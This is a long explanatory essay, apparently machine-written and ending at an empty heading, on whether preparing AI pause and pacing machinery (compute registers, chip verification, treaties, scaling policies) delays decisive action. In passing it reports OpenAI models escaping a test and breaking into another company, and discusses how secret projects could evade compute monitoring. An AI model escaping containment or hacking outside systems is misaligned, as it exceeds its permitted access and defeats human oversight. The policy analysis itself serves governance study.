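# Whether preparing flexible AI governance delays decisive action such as a pause

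## Preparing to slow AI and slowing it now: what the dispute is about

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling how fast AI advances, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Many people who worry about advanced AI think it is right to build the means of slowing it first and decide later whether to use them. Others think that a government busy with preparations will put off that decision, perhaps until it is too late to matter.

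### Two letters and two bills

The letter opened with 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the public list saved on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reprints a rough estimate that only 4 percent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division had signed, with a far higher share among the best-known names. The letter is therefore better evidence of senior researchers' views than of the workforce's.

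The signatories argue that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone can understand or control. Society may then need to buy time. They appeal to a government because no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone stopped.

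It is much less clear what the signatories want to do with the tools. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". Some of them might, though. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development", and that it would be prudent to have the infrastructure ready. Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, signed but said "I'm not in favor of stopping". The wording was loose enough for both of them to sign. thezvi considers this its great merit, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, calls it soft-pedalling.

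An earlier letter put the steps in the opposite order. In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), more than 31,000 people called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly, but the companies did not pause. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, stressed in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market.

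It would be a mistake to read the 2023 letter as a call for action without preparation. Its signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, outside audits and rules on liability. They wanted the halt to supply the time in which to build all this, whereas the 2026 signatories want the building done before anyone decides on a halt. Nor are these two separate groups of people. Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton, both researchers at Google DeepMind, appear on the Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories from 2023 and again on the list from 2026. (Soares signed only the first.)

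OpenAI's statements about when to slow down help explain why some people are suspicious of preparation. The 2023 letter quoted OpenAI as saying that "at some point" the most advanced developers might need to limit how fast they increased their computing power, and the signatories replied, "That point is now." When OpenAI endorsed the 2026 letter, more than three years later, it placed the need to pace AI "at some point in the future". One company's choice of phrase proves little, and OpenAI was by then asking for tools it had not asked for before, but critics of preparation expect the date for slowing down to keep being postponed in this way.

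By autumn 2026, legislators on both sides of the Atlantic had proposed immediate action against superintelligence, roughly AI that outdoes humans at most kinds of thinking. A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, signed by about 134,000 people, had already called for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public strongly supports it. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September 2026 that combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes a halt to advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has written clear rules, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Several AI company employees endorsed the bill, as Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill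 to ban artificial superintelligence*. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, had also signed the July letter. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill two weeks earlier, on 8 September. Drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, it would put anyone who deliberately or recklessly works towards superintelligence at risk of life imprisonment (ControlAI, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused, though it was reportedly considering narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Bills from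 individual members very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). The House of Commons scheduled its first main-chamber debate on regulating advanced AI for 19 November, more than two months after Sobel proposed the ban. The debate's stated aims were binding rules for the most powerful systems and a British lead on international cooperation (Davies 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

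### The terms

The British bill is a handy source of examples, because it contains a ban and much of the apparatus for enforcing one.

*Governance machinery* means the institutions, legal powers, and monitoring and verification tools that governments would need in order to slow or stop AI development. The bill's register of computing suppliers is a small part of it. A minister would list the main firms that provide AI computing power, and each firm would have to record how much each customer gets and, as far as it knows, for what purpose. The register would not stop AI development by itself, but without one, officials who had ordered a halt would struggle to find out whether anyone had obeyed.

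A *flexible framework* is a set of rules or commitments whose thresholds, duties or dates someone can change later without starting again. The bill lists "precursor skills", dangerous abilities whose growth suggests that superintelligence is getting closer. Breaking into computer networks without human direction is one. If a new danger appeared, the minister could add it with Parliament's approval and would not need a new Act. In some flexible frameworks, whoever can tighten a threshold can also relax it.

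*Decisive action* is a binding step that slows or stops the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. The clause of the British bill that makes it a crime to pursue automated AI research would count. Much government intervention does not count, even when it is drastic. Nolan reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with US export controls. The suspension cut off access to finished models but left the company free to develop the next ones.

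A *pause* is a halt to the development of more capable frontier AI, for a fixed time, like the six months of the 2023 letter, or until stated conditions are met, as in the Sanders and Casar bill. *Pacing* means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, without necessarily halting them. One example is the limit on the growth of computing power that OpenAI floated before the 2023 letter. Pacing counts as decisive action if it is binding and slows the frontier, which excludes voluntary promises to be careful. There is no sharp line between the two, since a strict enough limit is effectively a pause.

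### Why the order of steps matters

If AI advanced slowly, the order would matter little. The urgency comes from *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. Each generation might build the next one faster than people could. Nolan recounts that Anthropic published research in June 2026 arguing that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code in the company's codebase. This is evidence that the process has begun, but not that it has run away, because writing code is only part of research and somebody still has to decide what is worth trying. People with *short timelines* expect AI that can automate AI research or is comparably dangerous within a few years. When he signed the letter, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts thought an "intelligence explosion", a runaway version of this process,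 was plausible within two years.

The people closest to the technology are uneasy too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September, after OpenAI models had escaped a test and broken into another company, that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported the remark. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend.)

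The risk of preparing first depends on how much time is available. Suppose good governance machinery takes three years to build. If dangerous AI is ten years away, a government can build the machinery and still have seven years to use it. If dangerous AI is two years away, a government that follows the same plan will act too late. But a short timeline does not straightforwardly favour acting first, because a ban that nobody can verify might also fail within those two years. Having less time makes it more serious both to prepare for too long and to act before a ban can be verified.

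### Three questions that run together

Arguments about the letter tend to mix up three questions: whether anyone should slow AI at all, when they should do so, and whether building governance machinery makes decisive action come sooner or later. The dispute over preparation is about the third question. It is a question of cause and effect, and people who disagree about the first two can still investigate it together. The *delay argument* is the claim that preparation makes decisive action later or less likely than it would otherwise be.

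When to slow AI and how preparation affects later action are separate questions that are easily confused. On timing, thezvi thought, at least until OpenAI's models broke out, that it was too early to force the companies to slow down and that the tools for doing so were poor. On the effect of preparation, he thinks that if nobody lays the groundwork in advance, it will be too late to coordinate well. Somebody could accept his view on timing and still fear that politicians will treat the groundwork as a reason to do nothing more.

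The claim that preparation causes delay depends on what would have happened without it. A monitoring programme cannot delay a ban that Congress was never going to pass, and given the prospects of the two bills in 2026, an early ban was not the obvious alternative. Proponents of the delay argument can reply that prospects change, and that a weak measure today might take away support that a strong one would have gathered by next year.

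### The main positions

The 2023 letter and the sponsors of the two bills favour acting now and settling the details afterwards. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a national ban as "a first step toward an international agreement". Sobel argues that the longer governments put off international talks, the greater the danger of losing control. Both bills leave important rules for officials to write later, but their sponsors do not treat the missing rules as a reason to wait.

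Some people want to prepare now to slow AI but decide later whether to do it. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, does not know whether or when slowing AI will be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says preparation is needed because coordinating a change of pace will be hard. The weakness of this position is that it does not specify who will make the later decision, or on what evidence.

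Others support pacing AI development but reject any pause. McCoy comes close to this view, welcoming coordinated pacing but promising to fight any permanent pause and any "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". Amodei has since made pacing proposals too. If governments ended up with only a modest limit on the pace of development, people with this view would say that preparation had worked, while supporters of a ban would say that it had drawn effort away from one. The two groups could agree on what happened and still disagree about whether preparation had delayed anything worthwhile.

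Finally, many people do not want to slow AI. Some expect a pause to give China the lead. Some worry about losing AI's benefits, which even Sobel describes as vast for science and medicine. Others object to the proposed laws. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen argues that AI already in use has the traits that the American bill would outlaw. The objection has some force, since Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The much narrower British definition covers only systems that can damage national security by neutralising or circumventing the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. A better definition would fix the problem Schlangen raises, but would not resolve the worries about China or lost benefits.

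Some people who hold this last view oppose preparation, although they might be expected to welcome it if they believed that it delays a pause. thezvi describes opponents who cry "international tyranny" at any groundwork for a deal, whatever its contents. They seem to assume that a government that has prepared to slow AI will do so, while the critics who want a ban soonest fear that it won't.

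## The argument that preparation delays action

The delay argument mostly turns up in fragments, because the people who make it were objecting to different things. Some disliked AI companies' safety policies, some the wording of the July letter, and some the habit of waiting for a disaster before acting. Their objections fit together into an argument with four premises:

1. Modest measures lower the demand for strong ones.
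2. Governance frameworks often fail to produce the action that people built them for.
3. When flexible conditions are about to bind, somebody loosens or postpones them.
4. There may be too little time left to finish preparing.

The conclusion is that preparation makes decisive action later or less likely.

### What the conclusion depends on

The premise about demand is the only one in which preparation makes anything worse. A framework that never leads to a pause has not delayed one if there would have been no pause anyway. The same is true when a company raises a danger threshold just before one of its models reaches it. A shortage of time makes any delay more harmful, but does not cause delay. The conclusion therefore depends on the premise about demand, or on some other way in which preparation hinders decisive action, such as using up the time of people who would have campaigned for it.

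The other three premises matter because preparation could also help. It might weaken the demand for a pause this year and still make a pause more likely in the end, because governments would have the machinery to carry one out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance of a pause in time if nobody prepares, and that preparing cuts the chance of an early pause to 6 percent. In the other 94 percent of cases, governments could still use the machinery. If they do so in time in more than about 4.3 percent of those cases (4 divided by 94), preparation has raised the overall chance of a pause. So anyone who accepts the premise about demand must also argue that governments will rarely use the machinery, or will use it too late. Stalled frameworks, slipping conditions and short timelines are all reasons to expect that.

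The delay argument is strongest when decisive action was already a real prospect. If preparing cuts the chance of an early pause from 50 percent to 30, for example, governments would have to use the machinery they had prepared to pause later in about 29 percent of the cases without an early pause to make up the loss. Even when preparation makes a pause more likely overall, some pauses will come later than they would have without it, so a critic could be right that preparation causes delay but wrong that it makes a pause less likely.

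### The 2023 quarrel over company policies

People who largely agreed that AI was dangerous debated the premise about demand most fully in 2023, when they disagreed about *responsible scaling policies*. Under these policies, AI companies commit to test their models for dangerous abilities and to stop scaling up if their safeguards are inadequate for what the tests find. Such a policy is a flexible framework that includes a conditional pause, and companies have since rewritten theirs.

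In the post "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy", Connor Leahy and Gabe claimed that many people who worked on AI safety privately believed that all progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) should stop, but endorsed scaling policies much more loudly. As a result, they wrote, when they talked to politicians, investors and researchers about a moratorium, they were told that they were a minority and that there was an acceptable way to carry on. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that promoted the policies, had called its proposal a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. According to Leahy and Gabe, the companies racing to build the technology used these arguments against them.

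This is testimony from two campaigners about their own conversations. It is decent evidence that opponents of a moratorium used the policies as an argument, but much weaker evidence that the listeners would otherwise have supported one. The post also ties the causal claim to an accusation of lying, which readers disputed. One pointed out that somebody can want a minimum wage of $20 an hour and campaign for $15 without being dishonest. Another doubted that most people at the organisations in question thought all progress should stop, and if they didn't think so, they were hiding nothing. These replies don't refute the causal claim, because modest policies could crowd out a moratorium even if everyone involved were honest.

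Holden Karnofsky, who had spent months helping to get the policies adopted, addressed that claim more directly. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote in 2023 that the world would pause if it were up to him. He put the risk of a world run by AI with the wrong goals above 10 percent if companies developed advanced AI soon on their current course. But he feared that campaigning for a pause would produce a partial one. Researchers might move to other countries, or governments might restrict large training runs but not work on better algorithms, so that progress would be faster than ever when the restriction ended. He hoped to build a wider coalition around agreeing to stop under certain conditions, which people who thought the danger remote could still support.

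Karnofsky admitted that governments might treat the company policies as sufficient, but he thought the risk was low. If there was strong political support for tougher rules, politicians would treat whatever the industry had accepted as only a minimum. If there was little support, having conditional pauses in the industry's standards at all would be a gain. His argument is weak in taking the level of support as given, because Leahy and Gabe complained that experts who promoted the policies were lowering it. His reply works if support for a pause depends mainly on events, such as accidents and elections, but not if politicians are guided by what the experts ask for.

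Asking for a pause does not by itself avoid the risk of a modest measure crowding out a stronger one, because a pause can itself be the modest measure. In 2023 an author at the blog Planned Obsolescence wanted to slow AI immediately and then slow it further, but was unsure about the call for a six-month pause. The author thought that steps in the right direction that are too small might lead to larger ones, or might leave people "misled about what it's going to take to solve the problem". Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he refused to sign the letter calling for it because he thought the signatories were asking for too little.

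### Soares's reading of the July letter

Three years later Nate Soares criticised the July 2026 letter clause by clause, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the criticism and answered it. Soares objected first to the opening remark that a better future with AI "is not guaranteed". He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20 percent or above 90 percent, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, someone would close it immediately.

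He suspected that politicians would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out and hack companies, while the signatories meant AI that replaces humanity. He also suspected that the terms "security measures" and "oversight" would make readers think normal techniques could solve the problem, although he considers human security measures useless once recursive self-improvement is under way. He would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

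The worry is that people who underestimate the danger will be reassured and settle for too little. It is not an objection to building the tools. Soares called the request to build them "pretty decent", apart from the word "pace", and was glad that the statement existed.

Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's version was better on the merits, but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatories. He also approved of the letter's deliberate vagueness about risks. In his view, people first have to agree that security measures are necessary, and advocates can show later that they are not enough. We can't know how many signatures a stronger letter would have lost, but his claim is easy to believe because Vie McCoy signed while rejecting any stop. It is less clear whether a thousand names on a mild request do more good than, say, two hundred on a strong one.

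Some early signs suggest that the mild letter raised expectations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who works on plans for slowing AI, became substantially more optimistic that humanity would choose wisely, largely because of the letter. A reader of Mowshowitz's blog who sometimes talks to policymakers commented that such public signals give them cover for a wider range of actions. If that is right, a modest request can increase the demand for strong measures. But both are impressions from the first days, and another reader expected the letter to have no effect on American policy.

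### Frameworks that stall and conditions that slip

Critics of existing AI governance mostly complain that it is inadequate. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, recounts that the Trump administration responded to Anthropic's Mythos model with voluntary reviews of AI systems before release, and later with export controls. These steps deal with hacking, but he thinks they fall far short of dealing with superintelligence. Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes a similar complaint about Britain's AI Security Institute in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. The institute does research and evaluates models only on a voluntary basis, so it "cannot defend us" if anyone builds a superintelligent system.

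Both men have found governance machinery that does not lead to decisive action by itself, but neither has shown that it prevents such action. Britain has had its institute since 2023 and has not banned superintelligence, but countries without such an institute have not banned it either.

A recent example from OpenAI fits the premise that conditions loosen over time. In August 2026, the company announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities in one of its systems. Critical is the most dangerous rating in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for judging such risks. Bilge and Miotti write in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (2026) that the Financial Times reported the following week that OpenAI had dismantled the team that decides whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold. A company can dismantle a team without loosening its thresholds, and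 somebody else may have taken over the work, but the timing is awkward because OpenAI had just said that one of its systems might have reached the highest threshold.

Conditions can also fail without anyone tampering with them. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, disputes the common assumption that conditional pauses are easier to win than immediate ones. A company that has promised to stop under certain conditions must later decide whether they have been met, while watching its rivals and relying on ambiguous evidence, which companies tend not to act on. Irving would prefer that one company pause its capabilities research on its own terms, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume if no other company follows. That plan also contains a condition, but the company would pause before anyone had to interpret it.

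### Acting while there is time

The premise about time leads some people to reverse the usual order of steps. Supporters of PauseAI, a campaign for a worldwide halt, want to pause first and sort out the technical details afterwards. The head of its American organisation says this is because the world is already in too much danger. Lifland (2026) gives a more detailed version in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the lead.

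These plans accept the risk of a clumsy pause. Katja Grace thinks the risk is well worth accepting, because the stakes of too much regulation are "minuscule" next to those of too little (*Live disagreements with people around me*, 2026). Badly designed rules would often slow AI by accident, which she counts as the same sort of error as too much regulation. Her comparison will not persuade anyone who expects a pause to hand the lead to China, or who thinks the danger is exaggerated. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, considers it a blunder to halt progress and resume in a worse position. He warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that unless people work out pacing mechanisms today, "policymakers will reach for a flawed version tomorrow".

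*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to ban superintelligence "instead of waiting for another warning shot", meaning an incident that alarms people without being a catastrophe. It was published in September, after OpenAI's models had attacked another company. A government that waits for another warning shot is relying on a trigger it has not defined, so it can always decide that the last incident was not bad enough.

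Miotti's other argument, from his June essay, is that a ban is enforceable now but may not stay so. The most advanced chips come almost entirely from one Taiwanese manufacturer, which depends on machines from a single Dutch company. The data centres are large enough to track from space, as the Federation of American Scientists did with one in the United Arab Emirates using free satellite images. Better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. If Miotti is right, governments need less preparation than they suppose, since much of what they would monitor is already visible. But the prospect of losing the ability to monitor is also a reason to start monitoring at once, so the argument supports urgent preparation about as well as an urgent ban.

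### How preparing could cause a delay

The simplest way preparation could delay action is by taking up people's time. Few people know enough about both AI and law to draft a workable ban, and if they spend a year on methods of verifying chips, they can't spend it drafting one. Karnofsky may be an example, since he spent months working on company policies although he would have preferred a worldwide pause. But he was unsure whether campaigning for a pause would do good, so he might not have joined the campaign anyway.

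Preparation can also reassure the public. A voter who hears that the AI Security Institute tests powerful models may assume, without anyone misleading them, that it can stop a dangerous one, and so see no need for a ban.

Third, officials could use unfinished preparations as a reason to wait. The July signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the frontier. A minister who receives a proposal for a pause could quote them and promise to reconsider it when the tools are ready. Waiting may be the right decision, because a pause that nobody can check might collapse. The danger of delay is greatest when nobody has decided what "ready" means, since officials can always find something to improve.

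Lastly, preparation gives opponents of a pause a respectable alternative to support. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would not use any model that advances the frontier for research on making future AI more capable until 14 days after training it. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plans to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the only safe thing was to stop the car. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he decides that he should have written 85 instead of 50. A rival company that wanted to avoid stricter limits could now offer the same 14 days and look responsible. Amodei openly calls the waiting period a "first small step", and in a passage that Lifland quotes he describes pausing AI as "both infeasible and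 undesirable".

### Distraction and excuse

Preparation can delay action whether or not anyone intends it to. People who sincerely want to be ready for decisive action may get distracted from it while they prepare, and others may support preparation as an excuse to avoid acting. A firm deadline may be enough to help people who are distracted, but those who want an excuse will look for a way around it.

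Participants in the debate often argue about motives. Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed the July letter, is certain that the other signatories he knows are sincere. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), he suggests that some critics allege ulterior motives because it would be disturbing to believe that things are so serious. Karpf is more suspicious of Amodei's proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. An outsider learns more from people's commitments than from this argument about motives, because O'Callahan can vouch only for people he knows and Karpf's point about incentives holds even if Amodei is sincere.

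*Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) argues that a claim to control AI is checkable only if it includes a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. The equivalent for a plan to prepare is a deadline, a named decision-maker, and a default that applies if nobody reaches agreement. For example, a limit on computing power could take effect on a given day unless legislators vote against it. Without a default, anyone who wants more delay can get it by keeping the talks going.

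The July signatories asked for none of these. The omission is not a serious fault in a one-sentence request to a government, but it means that nobody could ever say the effort was overdue. Anthropic's 14-day promise does better on McKee's test because it contains a number and outsiders know which company made it, but it would slow AI very little.

Preparation without deadlines or defaults may drift, but their absence does not show whether the preparation is a distraction or an excuse. It helps to see how people respond when someone offers to supply them. Sincere preparers will usually accept a date, spend money on the tools, publish what they have finished and admit when they are late. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, showed some of this spirit when he commented on the letter's website that he hoped the companies would start designing the mechanisms before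 the government got involved. People who want an excuse tend to reject any date, oppose funding for the tools they say must come first, or add a new condition when someone has met the old one. One such act proves little, but it is harder to defend a company that does this every time a threshold gets close.

### Later than what?

The evidence so far does not favour the view that a pause would have come sooner without preparation. Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023, when the six months that the pause letter had asked for were nearly over. Companies had already ignored the letter before any such policy existed. The policies may still have stopped support for a pause from growing afterwards, but that is far harder to check.

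The record for 2026 is similar so far. At the United Nations in September, President Trump rejected any international scheme for governing AI. The tools that the July signatories wanted barely existed at the time. Some people who wanted faster action did not think preparation competed with it. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls that week for pacing and capacity-building, and also demanded immediate licensing, legal liability and a halt to recursive self-improvement.

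Preparation diverts effort only if the people involved would otherwise have worked for something stronger, and many of the July signatories would not have. Similarly, giving politicians a respectable alternative to a pause causes delay only if they would not have rejected a pause anyway, for instance over concerns about China or lost benefits. The delay argument therefore applies only to people who were open to decisive action and settled for less.

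That group could suddenly become large if a serious accident made politicians who had never considered a pause willing to act within weeks. Leicht expects that a government with nothing ready would then choose a badly designed measure. A proponent of the delay argument would expect a government with modest measures ready to choose one of those and feel that it had dealt with the problem.

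## The case for preparing before acting

If a serious accident persuaded a government to stop frontier AI development, its legislature could pass a law within days, but officials might still not know where all the chips were, what people were using them for, or whether rival countries had stopped too. People who want to prepare first think a halt needs several things that nobody can put together in an emergency.

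### The components of a halt

Some of the most detailed designs for preparation come from people who strongly favor a halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let the world stop AI development on demand. Barnett and Scher ultimately want a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, possibly lasting decades, until researchers have good reason to think they can continue without a catastrophe. They want the Off Switch first because governments do not yet agree that a moratorium is necessary, but they think nobody should object to being able to stop.

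Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Pause Button" that would work only by restricting computing power. One of them, Joep Meindertsma, belongs to PauseAI, a campaign whose supporters want to stop first and settle the technical details later. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, went further and drafted a treaty centred on the United States and China. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had noted that few people had attempted anything so concrete. Although a government might borrow these designs as an excuse not to act, the people who wrote them are hardly looking for one.

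A halt has to begin with an inventory of chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips, so in principle officials can find them. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police combine supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power-consumption data, whistleblower tips and short-notice inspections. They reject the easier option of tracking only new chips, even though these will soon outnumber old ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also reject relying on owners to declare their chips, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding some.

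As Miotti says, satellites can find the largest data centres, but they can't spot a few dozen chips in an office building. The draft treaty would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Without an inventory of chips, a halt would bind only the companies whose data centres are already known.

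Officials also need to know what the chips are doing. The same chip can train a new model or run an old one for customers, so inspectors would have to tell the difference if a halt left existing products alone. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors on site and gradually replace some of their work with tamper-resistant devices on the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues list hardware that limits how much computation a chip can do, licences that chips need to keep working, and fixed groups of chips that nobody can link into a larger cluster. They concede that some of these tools, especially those that require new hardware, are not ready to use. Without verification, a company or country could cheat in secret, and even if nobody did, participants might suspect each other and leave.

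To enforce a pause, officials need legal powers to demand records, enter data centres, license large training runs, check who is buying chips, and seize chips from anyone who disobeys. Legal authority is the easiest component to overlook, because a government that can announce a halt seems to have it already. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the whole arrangement to taxation. A tax code defines what people owe, employers withhold some of it from wages, and auditors look for evasion afterwards. People ignore unenforced rules, and auditors need clear rules to identify violations. A pause announced without legal powers would only be a request, like the one companies ignored in 2023.

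Controlling chips works only for a limited time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses an estimate that the necessary computation halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow this progress, since fewer people would be working on it with fewer chips, but AI that automates research could speed it up. If the halving time fell to four months, these projects could catch up in half the time.

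Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some AI research, though they admit this is normally a bad idea. They think governments could verify the restriction through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, is more doubtful. He thinks the United States might be able to confirm that China was not building new data centres, but could hardly rule out a small secret team working on algorithms. He would find any surveillance that could rule it out frightening in itself. He thinks controls on computing power could hold for at least a few years, but that this problem may make a pause lasting decades unworkable.

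### Agreement between rivals, and a way to resume

An international agreement matters because a country that stops alone may lose its lead. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did not make others stop, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. The treaty they propose would put the two countries on an executive council, which could admit others. It would use benefits and sanctions to bring in the rest of the world.

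Carlsmith disputes the common view that such rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma. He imagines two countries that want to win but also want to survive. Each puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent if it builds superintelligence itself and 60 percent if its rival builds it first, so it would rather race than let its rival get there first. But if neither races, the chance is 10 percent. A country that expected its rival to hold back would raise the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 percent by racing, and could easily decide that winning was not worth the added risk.

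In a situation like this, called a stag hunt, each side will cooperate if it is confident that the other will. Monitoring could provide some of that confidence. The numbers are illustrative, and Carlsmith points out that a government that does not believe in the danger might race regardless. Monitoring would also not stop a country that openly expelled the inspectors. Scher and colleagues would respond first with diplomacy and sanctions, and then with other ways of disrupting the country's AI projects. Carlsmith discusses cyberattacks and military strikes as a last resort, and even deliberately building approved data centres where other countries could hit them. He acknowledges that this could start a war.

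The remaining component is a way to end the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment researchers have spent years solving problems, experts agree that the methods work, and there are strong controls on misuse. They leave the details open. Holden Karnofsky's essay *We're Not Ready* describes a series of pauses. Each would end when it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and the next would begin before anyone went beyond that point. He thinks decades of pauses and small steps might be appropriate.

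That scheme needs more oversight than a single halt, because somebody has to judge every step. Within one country, a company could give a neutral regulator a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a given system is acceptably safe to train or use. The regulator could keep the company's secrets from its competitors. Carlsmith thinks this would be much harder between countries. An American safety case might contain the country's most valuable algorithms, and Chinese members of an international panel could pass them to a secret project at home. He also suspects that a halt is less likely to win support without a plan for approving further development. If governments adopted a halt without such a plan, they would have no agreed way to decide whether it had served its purpose, and the most impatient might leave without waiting for the others to agree.

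Scher and colleagues propose building up to the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and measures to establish trust, because the political will for the full version does not exist. Critics of preparation would point out that the early stages are the easiest, and that a government could complete them, take the credit and go no further.

### The price of being able to stop

Building the ability to stop AI development could do harm even if no government ever ordered a halt, so Barnett and Scher are too optimistic in thinking it should be uncontroversial. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its technological lead under their treaty, that the treaty might expose sensitive information, and that it includes measures an authoritarian government could abuse, such as centralised computing and the tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course is worse,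 since one to ten people might control a superintelligence built by a private company.

Concentration of power is also one of Carlsmith's main concerns. He thinks the problem is manageable within a country, where a regulator could permit or forbid AI development without owning the technology, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. Rival countries have no such neutral body between them, so the enforcer of a worldwide halt might well be a government with powerful AI of its own. He also warns that democracies could restrain themselves in ways that let authoritarian countries overtake them.

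Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely but government abuse is quite likely has a reason to oppose preparations for a pause as well as the pause itself. The risk of abuse varies considerably between preparations. A register of large data centres gives officials much less power over people than a programme for monitoring researchers, and a government could set up the register without the monitoring.

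### Option value

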